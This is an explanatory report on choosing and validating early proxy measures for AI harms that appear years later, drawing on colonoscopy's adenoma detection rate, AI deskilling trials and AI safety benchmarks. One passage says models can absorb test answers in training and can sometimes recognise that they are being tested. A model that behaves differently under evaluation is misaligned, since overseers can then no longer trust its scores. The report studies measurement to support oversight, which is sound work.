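# Choosing, validating and protecting proxy safety measures for AI harms that appear years later

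## Late harms and the colonoscopy example

A late harm becomes visible only months or years after the act or deployment that caused it. For example, pupils who rely on a chatbot for homework may turn out, in an exam two years later, to have learned less than they would have alone. A program that an AI model wrote this year may contain a flaw that nobody finds until much later. Anyone who wants to limit such harms cannot wait to count them, and so needs a proxy measure, which is something that can be measured early and that there is reason to think predicts the late harm. Such a measure is fairly easy to invent, but finding out whether it really predicts the harm takes years, and once money or careers depend on the score, people have a reason to raise it without reducing the harm.

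Doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, have worked with this problem since 2002. That year a US task force proposed scoring each doctor by the share of examinations in which they find a particular type of precancerous growth, as a proxy for cancers that appear years later. Since then, researchers have checked the score against cancer registries, critics have challenged it, specialist societies have redefined it, and AI software that marks growths on the screen has made it harder to interpret. AI developers and regulators have no proxy measure with a comparable history.

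### Why ordinary oversight fails

Makers ordinarily oversee a product by testing it, releasing it, watching for complaints and accidents, and repairing or withdrawing it in response. This works when harm appears soon after use and can be traced to the product. But suppose an AI tutor weakens its users' grasp of mathematics, and the loss shows up in examinations three years later. By then three years' worth of pupils have learned from the tutor. The developer has also replaced it several times, so the results reflect a version nobody uses any more. Much else has changed in the pupils' schools, so even a clear drop in marks is hard to attribute to the tutor.

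Incident reporting does little to address late harms. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the European Union's AI Act requires serious-incident reports and monitoring after sale for high-risk systems. But someone has to notice an incident before reporting it, and a pupil who has learned less than she might have doesn't notice the loss. The essay also cites a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose experts judged monitoring after release to be underdeveloped compared with testing before it. Better monitoring would help with many harms, but late harms would still take years to appear.

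### Which AI harms could be late

Possible late harms include loss of unaided skill, dependence on chatbots, flaws in AI-written software that surface years later, and gradual shifts in belief. General-purpose chatbots have been in mass use for only about four years, so nobody can yet have observed any of their effects that take longer than that to appear.

Three of the four harms are best treated as conjecture. A person who consults a chatbot on every decision might find after some years that they manage badly without it. A flaw in AI-written code can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it or an unusual input triggers it, and many programs may share the flaw if the same model wrote them. A chatbot that leans slightly to one side might shift its users' opinions too gradually for them to notice. The mechanisms are believable, and researchers can test parts of each in the short run, but whether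 the harms build up slowly over years remains a guess.

There is more evidence for loss of skill. In the usual experiment, people work with AI and then without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve. The experimenters had given the assistant the solutions, so people could get one just by typing "answer?". They then removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. On those problems, the people who had used it did worse and persisted less than those who had always worked alone.

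In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) ran a similar test with logic puzzles. Participants who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, although people who ask for help may differ from those who do not. Scores earned with AI also overestimated how well the same people would do without it. This is a problem for choosing an early measure, because performance with the tool is usually the easiest thing to record.

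Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Compared with students who had no AI, those given a plain GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on a later unaided exam. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and did not detectably lower exam scores. In another trial, with 211 people, access to an assistant improved unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. Fan concludes that the evidence does not support claims of either benefit or harm across whole populations.

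Most of these experiments are far too short to show a late harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises the longest study, a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. The study linked AI adoption to higher homework scores, lower closed-book exam scores and longer-run penalties on entrance exams. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so these estimates depend on how well the researchers adjusted for other differences between them.

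Colonoscopy has become a test case for whether doctors lose skill after they start using AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres. In examinations without AI, these doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. A change in the mix of patients or the season may have contributed to the drop.

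A Norwegian trial found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. The results are compatible with odds of detection from 24% lower to 12% higher, so a modest loss of skill remains possible. Both teams counted growths, and neither yet knows whether any patient will develop cancer as a result.

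### What a colonoscopy prevents

During a colonoscopy, the doctor guides a tube to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while inspecting the lining. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer over years. Nearly all bowel cancers start as adenomas, according to Maida, Dahiya and colleagues (2024), in *Screening and Surveillance of Colorectal Cancer*, but fewer than 5% of adenomas ever become cancer, and the change probably takes at least ten years on average. The doctor can usually remove an adenoma during the same examination, which prevents it from becoming cancer.

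Measuring how much cancer colonoscopy screening prevents took more than a decade. *Long-term effects of colonoscopy screening on colorectal cancer incidence and mortality* (Kaminski, Kalager and Loberg, 2026) reports on 84,583 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden, a third of whom were invited to have one colonoscopy. After 13 years, 1.46% of the invited group had developed bowel cancer, compared with 1.80% of the rest. That is three or four fewer cancers for every thousand people invited, including those who did not have the colonoscopy. Bowel cancer killed 0.41% of the invited group and 0.47% of the rest, a difference that chance could explain.

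The trial also shows a drawback of waiting for late outcomes. Doctors carried out the examinations between 2009 and 2014, and the first results came out in 2022, according to Oslo University Hospital's *European trial led by Michael Bretthauer fast-tracked in The Lancet*. When the researchers designed the trial, they expected 0.82% of the uninvited group to die of bowel cancer. The actual figure was little more than half that, so the background death rate had shifted while they waited.

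An interval cancer is a bowel cancer diagnosed after a colonoscopy that did not find it. The doctor may have overlooked an adenoma or removed it incompletely, or the cancer may have grown from a new lesion. Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, counted cancers diagnosed between six months and ten years after the examination, and treated earlier ones as detected by the colonoscopy. The median time from colonoscopy to diagnosis was 39 months. Strictly, "interval cancer" covers only cancers that appear before the next recommended examination, so many sources use the broader term "post-colonoscopy colorectal cancer".

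The proxy measure for all this is the adenoma detection rate, or ADR, the percentage of a doctor's colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma and a pathologist confirms it:

ADR = (colonoscopies with at least one confirmed adenoma ÷ all colonoscopies that count) × 100

A doctor performs 200 colonoscopies that count toward her adenoma detection rate (ADR). She removes growths from 72 patients, and the pathologist confirms an adenoma in 60 of them, so her ADR is 60 ÷ 200, or 30%. A patient with five adenomas counts once, the same as a patient with one. A colleague also performs 200 colonoscopies but finds adenomas in only 30 patients, an ADR of 15%. If the two see similar patients, about 30 of his went home with an adenoma that she would probably have found.

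Older patients and men have more adenomas, so a doctor who sees many of them will score higher without being any better. Differences between patients that change a score without any difference in quality are called case mix.

The colonoscopies that count towards the ADR have changed over the years. The original proposal covered most patients aged 50 or over, and in 2006 the US specialist societies narrowed the measure to the first routine screening of people without symptoms (Rex, 2023, *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy*). In 2024 the same societies widened it again, advising that it include examinations for symptoms and follow-up examinations of people who have had growths before (ASGE, 2024, *ASGE and ACG Release Updated Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy*). The ADR is one of several ways to score detection. It is well regarded partly because Corley and colleagues found that patients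 of doctors with higher rates go on to have fewer interval cancers.

### Why doctors cannot judge their own misses

A doctor performing a colonoscopy doesn't see the adenomas she misses. Rex observes that even a doctor who is very poor at the procedure can therefore believe she is very good at it. Use of colonoscopes began to grow around 1970, but awareness that some doctors found far less than others began to appear only in the mid-to-late 1990s.

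To measure how many adenomas a colonoscopy misses, Rex, Cutler and colleagues (1997), in *Colonoscopic miss rates of adenomas determined by back-to-back colonoscopies*, gave 183 patients two colonoscopies on the same day, choosing at random whether the same doctor or a different one did the second. Any adenoma found only on the second examination was one that the first had missed. The first examination missed 24% of all adenomas, including 27% of those of 5 millimetres or less and 6% of those of a centimetre or more. The lower miss rate for large adenomas is somewhat reassuring, because adenomas generally grow before they become cancerous. The second examination must have missed some too, so the true rates were probably higher.

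Individual doctors missed between 17% and 48% of adenomas, according to Rex's later review, so even the best missed about one in six. With only 183 patients split among the doctors, each rate was based on a limited number of adenomas, and some of the spread must be luck.

Doctors could hardly learn from the cancers that follow their colonoscopies. In Corley and colleagues' data, 136 doctors had 712 interval cancers among their patients over 13 years, or about five each. A cancer was typically found more than three years after the examination, which the doctor had little reason to remember.

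The adenoma detection rate (ADR) gives an early hint of what doctors miss. To check whether that hint is reliable, researchers need an outcome record, a systematic record of the harms themselves that they can link to earlier exposure. Corley and colleagues used the cancer registries of California and of Kaiser Permanente, the health organisation whose patients they studied. Doctors who know they are being scored could also game the measure, which means raising their score without improving what it stands for. Because the ADR doesn't count any adenoma after the first in each patient, a doctor could remove one and hurry through the rest of the bowel without lowering her rate.

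### How AI differs from colonoscopy

Pathologists share a definition of bowel cancer, but there is no settled definition of losing a skill to AI, including how large the drop must be, on which tasks, and how long after the tool is removed. Even in colonoscopy research, measurement was inconsistent. Rutter, Beintaris and Valori (2018), in *World Endoscopy Organization Consensus Statements on Post-Colonoscopy and Post-Imaging Colorectal Cancer*, found that studies defined post-colonoscopy cancers and calculated their rates so differently that their results could not be compared, and the agreed method came 16 years after the ADR.

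AI also lacks a registry that links people's records of use to their later unaided performance. None of the studies of general-purpose assistants that Fan reviews makes this link on any meaningful scale. AI companies hold the records of use, schools and employers hold scattered evidence of skill, and the two are rarely combined.

The path from cause to harm is also clearer for colonoscopy than for AI. Adenomas can turn into cancers, so the ADR counts a step on the way to the harm, and removing an adenoma plausibly helps prevent cancer. For lost skill, the leading explanation is that people learn less when the AI does the thinking. Fan calls this a strong candidate but not an established one, because no trial in the review randomly assigned the thinking itself. The path is even less clear for slow shifts in belief.

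A doctor is also the same person from year to year, so a score based on last year's patients is still evidence about her, though her technique may drift. But AI developers replace their models every few months. With a new version every six months, a model would have had six successors by the time the median interval cancer in Corley and colleagues' data was diagnosed, and evidence about the original might not apply to the sixth.

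A model can also learn the answers to a test during training without anyone intending it, whereas a doctor has to decide to game the ADR. According to the Issues in Science and Technology essay, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data included several standard test sets. Models can sometimes also recognise that they are probably being tested.

The average doctor in Corley and colleagues' study performed 2,150 colonoscopies over the whole period, whereas a popular AI model can reach millions of people in its first weeks, with the same faults in every copy. But a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and give it the same task a thousand times, at little expense and without harming anyone. Rex and colleagues, by contrast, had to find 183 people willing to have two colonoscopies in a day to learn what doctors were missing.

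## Choosing a measure that stands for the late harm

A proxy measure has to count something on the path from an act to its late harm, so the first task is to write that path down. For colonoscopy the path is short. The doctor misses an adenoma or removes only part of it, and years later it becomes a cancer. Nearly every step has something to record: the minutes the doctor spends inspecting the lining, the growths she removes, the number a pathologist confirms as adenomas, the adenomas a second doctor finds after her, and the cancers her patients develop later.

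Rex names three considerations for choosing among such candidates: clinical relevance, feasibility and resistance to gaming. Relevance depends mostly on how few steps, and how few doubtful ones, separate the measure from the harm. A measure is feasible if an ordinary clinic can collect it soon enough and often enough to act on it. Relevance and feasibility conflict because the measures closest to a late harm are nearly always slow or expensive to collect, which is why proxies are needed.

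### Rex's seven indicators

Rex ranks seven indicators of detection by how directly each relates to preventing cancer. In the table, a polyp is any growth on the lining, harmless or not, and an advanced adenoma is one that is at least a centimetre across or looks more worrying under the microscope.

| Rank | Indicator | What it counts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Post-colonoscopy cancer rate | Cancers that appear after an examination that did not find them | Takes years, with few cancers per doctor |
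| 2 | Advanced adenoma miss rate | Advanced adenomas that only a repeat examination finds | Needs a second colonoscopy |
| 3 | Adenoma miss rate | Adenomas of any kind that only a repeat examination finds | Needs a second colonoscopy |
| 4 | Advanced adenoma detection rate | Examinations with at least one advanced adenoma | Depends on disputable judgements of size and grade |
| 5 | Adenomas per colonoscopy | Average number of adenomas per examination | More laboratory work and cost |
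| 6 | Adenoma detection rate (ADR) | Examinations with at least one adenoma | No credit for a second adenoma |
| 7 | Polyp detection rate | Examinations with at least one polyp | Rewards removing harmless growths |

The measure the profession adopted comes sixth. The cancer rate measures the harm directly, but Rex notes that with only a handful of such cancers per doctor, it might take several years or more to recognise a poor performer. That doctor would keep examining patients in the meantime. Miss rates would reveal the problem sooner, but measuring them requires a second colonoscopy, which a clinic cannot give every patient.

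One reason to count only advanced adenomas is that they are the growths most likely to become cancer. But the doctor estimates the size of a growth by eye, and pathologists often disagree about the microscopic features. A doctor whose score depends on advanced adenomas has a reason to record a growth of about 9 millimetres as 10, the size at which it counts as advanced.

The choice between the ADR and adenomas per colonoscopy was much closer. An average count includes every adenoma, so doctors have a reason to keep looking after they find the first. Rex considers it a serious alternative, and reports that about 0.6 adenomas per examination corresponds to the usual minimum ADR, while the best doctors find well over one. But a pathologist would have to confirm every growth separately, which could mean a separate bottle for each, and nobody has established how much better the count would predict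 cancer. The preference for the ADR rests largely on convenience and on the evidence researchers have since built up for it.

The polyp detection rate is more convenient still, because the clinic doesn't have to wait for a pathologist. But tiny harmless polyps are very common near the end of the bowel, and a doctor could raise her rate by removing them. Removing them doesn't raise the ADR, but calculating the ADR requires someone to enter laboratory results into a database, usually by hand. Pathologists are consistent in telling ordinary adenomas from other growths, so the count doesn't depend much on who examines the tissue.

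The US task force proposed the ADR in 2002, but the first study showing that it predicted cancer didn't come out until 2010. Until then, the case for the measure rested on what doctors knew about how adenomas become cancers. Anyone choosing a proxy for a new harm will also have to rely on what is known about how the harm develops, before any study has shown that the proxy predicts it.

A measure can also do well on all three criteria and still be of little use because nearly everyone passes. Doctors record how often they reach the far end of the bowel during a colonoscopy. Reaching it matters for prevention and is easy to document with a photograph. US doctors typically do so in well over 95% of cases, and Rex asks whether the target has become too easy to remain relevant.

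Norway weighed the same criteria and chose a different measure. Its national registry scores doctors by the share of their colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, according to Pedersen and colleagues. This measure needs no laboratory result, and the size limit excludes the tiniest growths, but it brings back the problem of judging size by eye. In Pedersen and colleagues' trial, inexperienced doctors started with a higher score than experienced ones, 31.9% against 28.3%. The researchers suggest that the beginners may have looked more carefully or overestimated the size of what they found.

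### What doctors gave up by choosing the ADR

Besides second adenomas, the ADR leaves out serrated lesions, growths that are often flat and pale and that become cancer by a different route. Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos (2026) estimate in *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* that 15–30% of bowel cancers arise this way. The specialist societies excluded these lesions because pathologists have trouble telling them from harmless polyps, and in some centres seem never to diagnose them. A small fraction of doctors have a high ADR but find few serrated lesions. Rex reports that low serrated detection predicts later cancer independently of the ADR, so these doctors' patients are at more risk than the ADR suggests.

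The ADR also doesn't measure how well a doctor removes the growths she finds. Biopsies taken around the site after removal suggest that some doctors leave tissue behind three times as often as others. When assessors watched doctors and scored their technique, some doctors removed growths competently in only 30% of cases, and doctors with a high ADR were not reliably better. The omission is easier to defend because missed growths cause more of the later cancers than poor removal does. Still, a clinic that wants to know how well its doctors remove growths has to measure that separately, and having an expert watch examinations or recordings takes a lot of time.

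### The path to losing a skill

The same procedure applies to professionals who use AI at work and may lose the ability to do without it. Suppose a hospital introduces software that marks growths during colonoscopy. Its doctors come to expect the marks and search less carefully themselves, so their unaided skill declines. One day a doctor overlooks an adenoma she would once have found, when the software is unavailable or fails to mark it, and some years later the patient has cancer.

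Several of these steps are uncertain. In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a benign form of skill loss that they call skill reallocation. A doctor who no longer has to scrutinise every frame might put the effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. On that view, a loss of unaided skill is only a proxy for the harm, which is the mistakes that follow from it.

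### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured doctors' unaided skill directly in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks growths, known as computer-aided detection (CADe), in November and December 2021. As part of a trial, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it.

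The researchers compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from about the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

The doctors' ADR without the software fell from 28.4% before it arrived to 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points, though the data are compatible with a drop of anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The rate fell at all four centres. More of the later patients were men, which should have raised the rate. With the software on, the doctors' ADR was 25.3%, lower than their unaided rate before it arrived, although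 chance could explain that difference.

The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. This measure is closer to cancer on Rex's ladder, but the result offers little reassurance because advanced adenomas are uncommon and the data are compatible with a change of about 0.03 in either direction, nearly half the starting figure.

The main difficulty in interpreting the study is that the centres became busier at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, counting those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 over periods of similar length. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor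 of clinical AI, suggested that the busier schedule could have left doctors tired or short of time. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection took, so they could not check whether doctors had hurried. They also had no centres without AI for comparison.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, was unsure whether the trial had randomly assigned all of the later unassisted patients, and thought that differences between the two groups probably remained after adjustment. The two centres with the highest starting rates also had the largest falls, with one dropping 12.1 points from 39.7%. If those starting rates were high by chance, they would have dropped anyway. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

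The study is also too small to judge individual doctors, who averaged about 76 unassisted colonoscopies each across both periods. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University, told GI & Hepatology News that his own ADR could vary by 8% or more by chance in so small a dataset. He still called the result "certainly a signal".

Osmani doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The cause makes no difference to a patient whose doctor overlooks an adenoma, but it matters for what the clinic should do next, because old habits might return within days of a warning, while a lost skill would need retraining. Three of the study's researchers, replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, described it as hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

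### Studies that found no loss

The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues found no significant fall in detection. By its last phase, the doctors had stopped using the software altogether, whereas the Polish study tested doctors who were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software.

Their different measures may also explain part of the disagreement. If doctors began to miss only adenomas smaller than 5 millimetres, the Polish measure, ADR, would fall, but the Norwegian measure would not change. The steady count of advanced adenomas in the Polish data fits this explanation, but it is too imprecise to be more than weak evidence.

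Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre that installed CADe in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023, matching patients with and without the software on recorded characteristics. Doctors who had started with an ADR of at least 25% maintained a higher rate when they worked without the software, and the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss caused by the software.

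A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), draws a less reassuring conclusion from the same Japanese data. Doctors working without the software found significantly more adenomas of at least 6 millimetres and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter attributes this to the marks on the screen, which it argues draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Matching can correct only for recorded characteristics, so it is also possible that patients with more serious disease were more often examined in rooms without the software.

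Training with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors trained with CADe and three trained without it, over the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each performed afterwards. The AI-trained doctors had an ADR of 35.5%, against 30.3% for the others, and also found more serrated lesions. With three doctors in each group, the difference could easily come from the individuals rather than their training. The study also looked at beginners acquiring a skill, so it is weak evidence on whether experienced doctors might lose one.

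Saridakis and colleagues call the evidence on skill loss inconsistent, which seems fair. A modest and perhaps temporary fall in skill is plausible, but nobody has established it. The studies do show that "unaided skill" is too vague to measure. Whoever chooses a measure has to decide what counts as success, whether to test people while they still use the tool or after they have stopped, and which earlier performance to compare them with.

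### Scoring measures of lost skill

The table lists candidate measures of skill loss among professionals who use AI. The scores are rough judgements, and some would differ between professions.

| Candidate measure | Closeness to the harm | Feasibility | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to patients or clients from work done without AI | High | Low | High |
| Errors that a second expert finds in work done without AI | High | Low to medium | High |
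| Success rate on days with the AI off, on dates the professional does not choose | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Share of deliberately planted AI errors that the professional catches | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Score on a standard set of test cases without AI | Low to medium | High | Low |
| Success rate with the AI on | Low | High | Low |
| Share of work done with AI | Low | High | Low |
| The professional's own estimate of their skill | Low | High | Low |

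The figures that are easiest to collect rank lowest. A success rate measured with the AI on combines the person's skill with the tool's, so it can rise while the person gets worse. Usage records show exposure, but some people may use the tool heavily without losing skill. Self-assessment is weak because people do not see what they miss, as Rex noticed with colonoscopists.

A check by a second expert might well be the best measure for work that stays on file, such as a radiologist's scans, a programmer's code or a lawyer's draft contract. Reviewing a random sample mainly takes the expert's time. The check is less practical in colonoscopy because the patient's bowel has to be examined again.

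For colonoscopy, the most practical of the closer measures is the unaided ADR, which is the ordinary rate restricted to examinations without the AI software. The Polish centres collected it by running the software on a calendar schedule and using their ordinary examination reports. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and scheduling deliberate practice with the AI off. The clinic would compare its unaided ADR with the rate from before the software arrived and use the drop, 6.0 percentage points in the Polish study, as its estimate of lost skill.

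Doctors can mildly game this measure, since they can see that the software is off and may look harder than usual. Rex describes a study in which researchers recorded doctors' colonoscopies first without their knowledge and then with it. The doctors generally knew how to examine the bowel well but did not always do so when they were unaware of the recording. An unaided ADR might therefore reflect what a doctor can do when she makes an effort, and overstate how well she does on an ordinary day when the software fails.

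The clinic also has to withhold the software on some days to obtain the score, which deprives patients of a benefit if the software does help them. The unaided ADR leaves out everything that the ordinary ADR leaves out, including serrated lesions and poor removal. It doesn't measure how a doctor behaves when the software is on and wrong, which would require something like the planted errors in the table. Nor does it measure how often doctors will have to work unaided. A clinic whose software hardly ever fails could tolerate a larger drop than one with frequent outages.

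The comparison also requires a record of performance from before the AI arrived. The Polish researchers had one because the centres had kept their old reports, including laboratory findings. In many other workplaces, people began using AI before anyone measured what they could do without it. An employer there could compare heavy users with light users, but the heavy users may have been less skilled to begin with.

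### What AI safety benchmarks measure

AI developers already score their models for safety, mostly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of these safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, classifying them by hand. They treat their counts more as signs of a trend than as exact figures.

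In 170 of the benchmarks, or 81%, the designers test only for risks that they defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of prompts that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. In another 33, they search for new variants of risks that researchers already understand, and in only two they look for wholly unforeseen behaviour. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result is the share of tests that a model passes or fails. The designers distinguish between more and less severe harms in just 36, and give a principled reason for the levels they use in 14 of those. In 68% of the benchmarks, each test is a single exchange, with one prompt and one answer.

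Yu and colleagues describe the result as a "proxy-of-a-proxy". A designer turns an idea such as "safety" into a set of prompts, then turns the model's answers into a number. Each step may lose part of the original idea. For instance, if a model's toxicity score falls by half, nobody knows whether its users encounter half as much harm.

A ladder in Rex's style for harmful answers, starting closest to the harm, might look like this:

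1. Recorded harm to users or other people.
2. Harmful answers in real conversations, graded by severity.
3. Benchmark failures, weighted by how severe each kind is and how often real users make such requests.
4. Benchmark failures, weighted only by how often real users make such requests.
5. The unweighted share of test prompts on which a model fails.

Most current benchmarks are on the lowest rung. An unweighted failure rate, like the polyp detection rate, is quick and easy to obtain but counts trivial and serious findings equally.

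Yu and colleagues show how to move up a rung by multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by the share of real requests that fall into it. Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model. It refused 95.1% of test prompts involving hate or toxicity and 84.8% of those involving sexual content, so its failure rates were 4.9% and 15.2%, about a threefold difference. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, however, hate or toxicity accounted for 0.14% of requests and sexual content for 5.93%. Multiplying gives about 7 failures per 100,000 requests for the first and about 900 for the second, a difference of roughly 130 times. (The paper prints a figure of about 120 per 100,000 for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula.)

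Frequency alone can also mislead. By the same calculation, self-harm produces the fewest failures of the four categories in the example, about one per 100,000 requests, but one bad answer there could contribute to a death. The third rung therefore includes severity.

Yu and colleagues apply that fuller weighting to teenagers' conversations about mental health. In scenarios involving suicide attempts that led to injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. After weighting for severity, how far each response fell short and estimated use, the potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times that from the Anthropic model, chiefly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. This result could help a regulator decide where to look first. It would be an unfair way to compare how careful the two developers are, because a company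 could improve its score by losing users. The estimates also rest on assumptions about how often teenagers have such conversations, and Yu and colleagues do not present them as counts of people harmed.

None of these measures tracks skill loss. A tutor that gives a pupil the complete and correct solution to every problem could pass every test for harmful answers, and a test with one prompt and one answer involves no pupil whose skill could change. A developer who wanted an early measure using only the model could count how often it gives a full solution when a learner asks for help. This count would be easy to collect but only indirectly related to the harm. The case for including it comes mainly from the trial with high-school mathematics students, where only the tutor that gave full solutions detectably lowered exam scores.

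## How much data a score needs

Even a well-chosen measure is unsuitable for grading a doctor if luck affects the score more than skill does. How much luck matters depends mainly on how many events the measure counts. Interval cancers are so rare that one doctor's count is mostly luck, whereas adenomas are common enough to give a usable score within a few years. For the same reason, AI developers can learn only a limited amount from testing a model for rare harmful answers.

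### Why cancers cannot grade a doctor

The doctors that Corley and colleagues studied had about five interval cancers each among their patients over 13 years. Suppose one doctor had exactly five. If the cancers occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95% confidence interval for a count of five runs from 1.6 to 11.7. The doctor's long-run average could therefore be less than half the observed count or more than double it.

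A doctor whose patients develop cancer at twice the average rate would expect about ten cancers in 13 years. That twofold difference is roughly the gap between the doctors with the lowest and highest detection rates in the Kaiser data. The interval for a count of ten is 4.8 to 18.4, which includes the average of five. If the clinic investigated every doctor with ten or more cancers among their patients, it would catch her only 54% of the time. It would also investigate about 3% of average doctors, or four of 136. Catching her about 80% of the time, with a similar share of false alarms, would take twice as much data, or about 25 years at this pace.

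Differences in workload make the raw counts even harder to compare. The doctors in the study had each performed between 355 and 6,005 colonoscopies. At the average rate, the least busy doctor would have about one interval cancer among their patients, and the busiest would have about 15.

Researchers can still use interval cancers to check the ADR by pooling many doctors' patients. The fifth of doctors with the lowest detection rates had 186 interval cancers among their patients, which is enough to estimate the group's cancer rate fairly precisely.

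### How many colonoscopies an ADR needs

A doctor with an ADR of 25% finds an adenoma in about 25 of her first hundred patients, so events accumulate much faster. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the rate and n is the number of examinations. For a rate of 25% from 100 examinations, the margin is 8.5 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 16.5% to 33.5%. With 500 examinations the margin falls to 3.8 points. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many examinations.

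Comparing two doctors is harder because both rates are uncertain. MacKenzie, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Which is the better polyp detection metric*, calculated how often a standard statistical test would detect various differences. The last column of the table gives their results for ADRs of 26% and 36%, which correspond to one doctor finding 50% more adenomas than the other.

| Colonoscopies per doctor | 95% margin around an ADR of 25% | Chance of detecting a difference between 26% and 36% |
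|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.0 points | 20% |
| 200 | 6.0 points | 61% |
| 500 | 3.8 points | 94% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 points | Nearly 100% |

The simulations were based on a New Hampshire registry to which the median doctor contributed about 90 colonoscopies a year. A yearly adenoma detection rate (ADR) for that doctor would reveal only very large differences. Adding earlier years makes the score more precise, but the clinic then takes longer to notice that a doctor has got worse.

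Counting only screening examinations reduces the data further. In the Kaiser study, screening accounted for 18% of colonoscopies, or about 420 per doctor over 13 years. This is a practical reason to use the wider definition that the US societies adopted in 2024. Another reason is that a rate based on all examinations predicted later cancer about as well as one based on screening alone, according to a research summary from the American College of Gastroenterology (2023).

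Detecting skill loss in a single doctor takes a lot of data. Suppose a doctor's unaided ADR fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, the drop in the Polish study. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, her clinic would need about 820 of her unaided colonoscopies from before the AI arrived and another 820 from afterwards. The doctors in the Polish study averaged 76 in total. A clinic that pools its doctors' data can detect an average decline, but it usually can't tell which doctors have declined.

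### Adjusting for different patients

A larger sample reduces the effect of chance on a score but does not correct for differences in case mix. *Colorectal Cancer and Precursor Lesion Prevalence in Adults Younger Than 50 Years* covers almost 300,000 people without symptoms. Doctors found adenomas in 26.9% of the males and 16.2% of the females, and in 21.9% of people aged 50 or over compared with 10.5% of younger people. At those rates, if 70% of one doctor's patients are men and 30% of another's are, their adenoma detection rates (ADRs) will differ by about 4 points even if the doctors are equally skilled.

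The reason for the examination can matter more. *Adenoma and Polyp Detection Rates in Colonoscopy according to Indication* (Boroff, Disbrow et al., 2017) reviewed 3,436 colonoscopies at one Mayo Clinic centre. The ADR was 50% in follow-up examinations of people with earlier adenomas, 33% in screening, 22% in patients with a change in bowel habit and 13% in those with colitis, an inflammation of the bowel. At these rates, a doctor who split her examinations equally between follow-up and screening would score about 42%, while an equally good colleague who split his between screening and changes in bowel habit would score about 28%.

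To adjust for such differences, an analyst first uses the records of all the doctors' patients to estimate each patient's chance of having an adenoma found. The analyst then adds up these chances for one doctor's patients to get the number expected for her. Suppose she sees mostly older men, and adenomas are expected to be found in 70 of her 200 patients. She finds them in 60, or 86% of the expected number. If the ADR for the whole group is 28%, her adjusted rate is 86% of that, or 24%, although her raw rate of 30% is above the group's.

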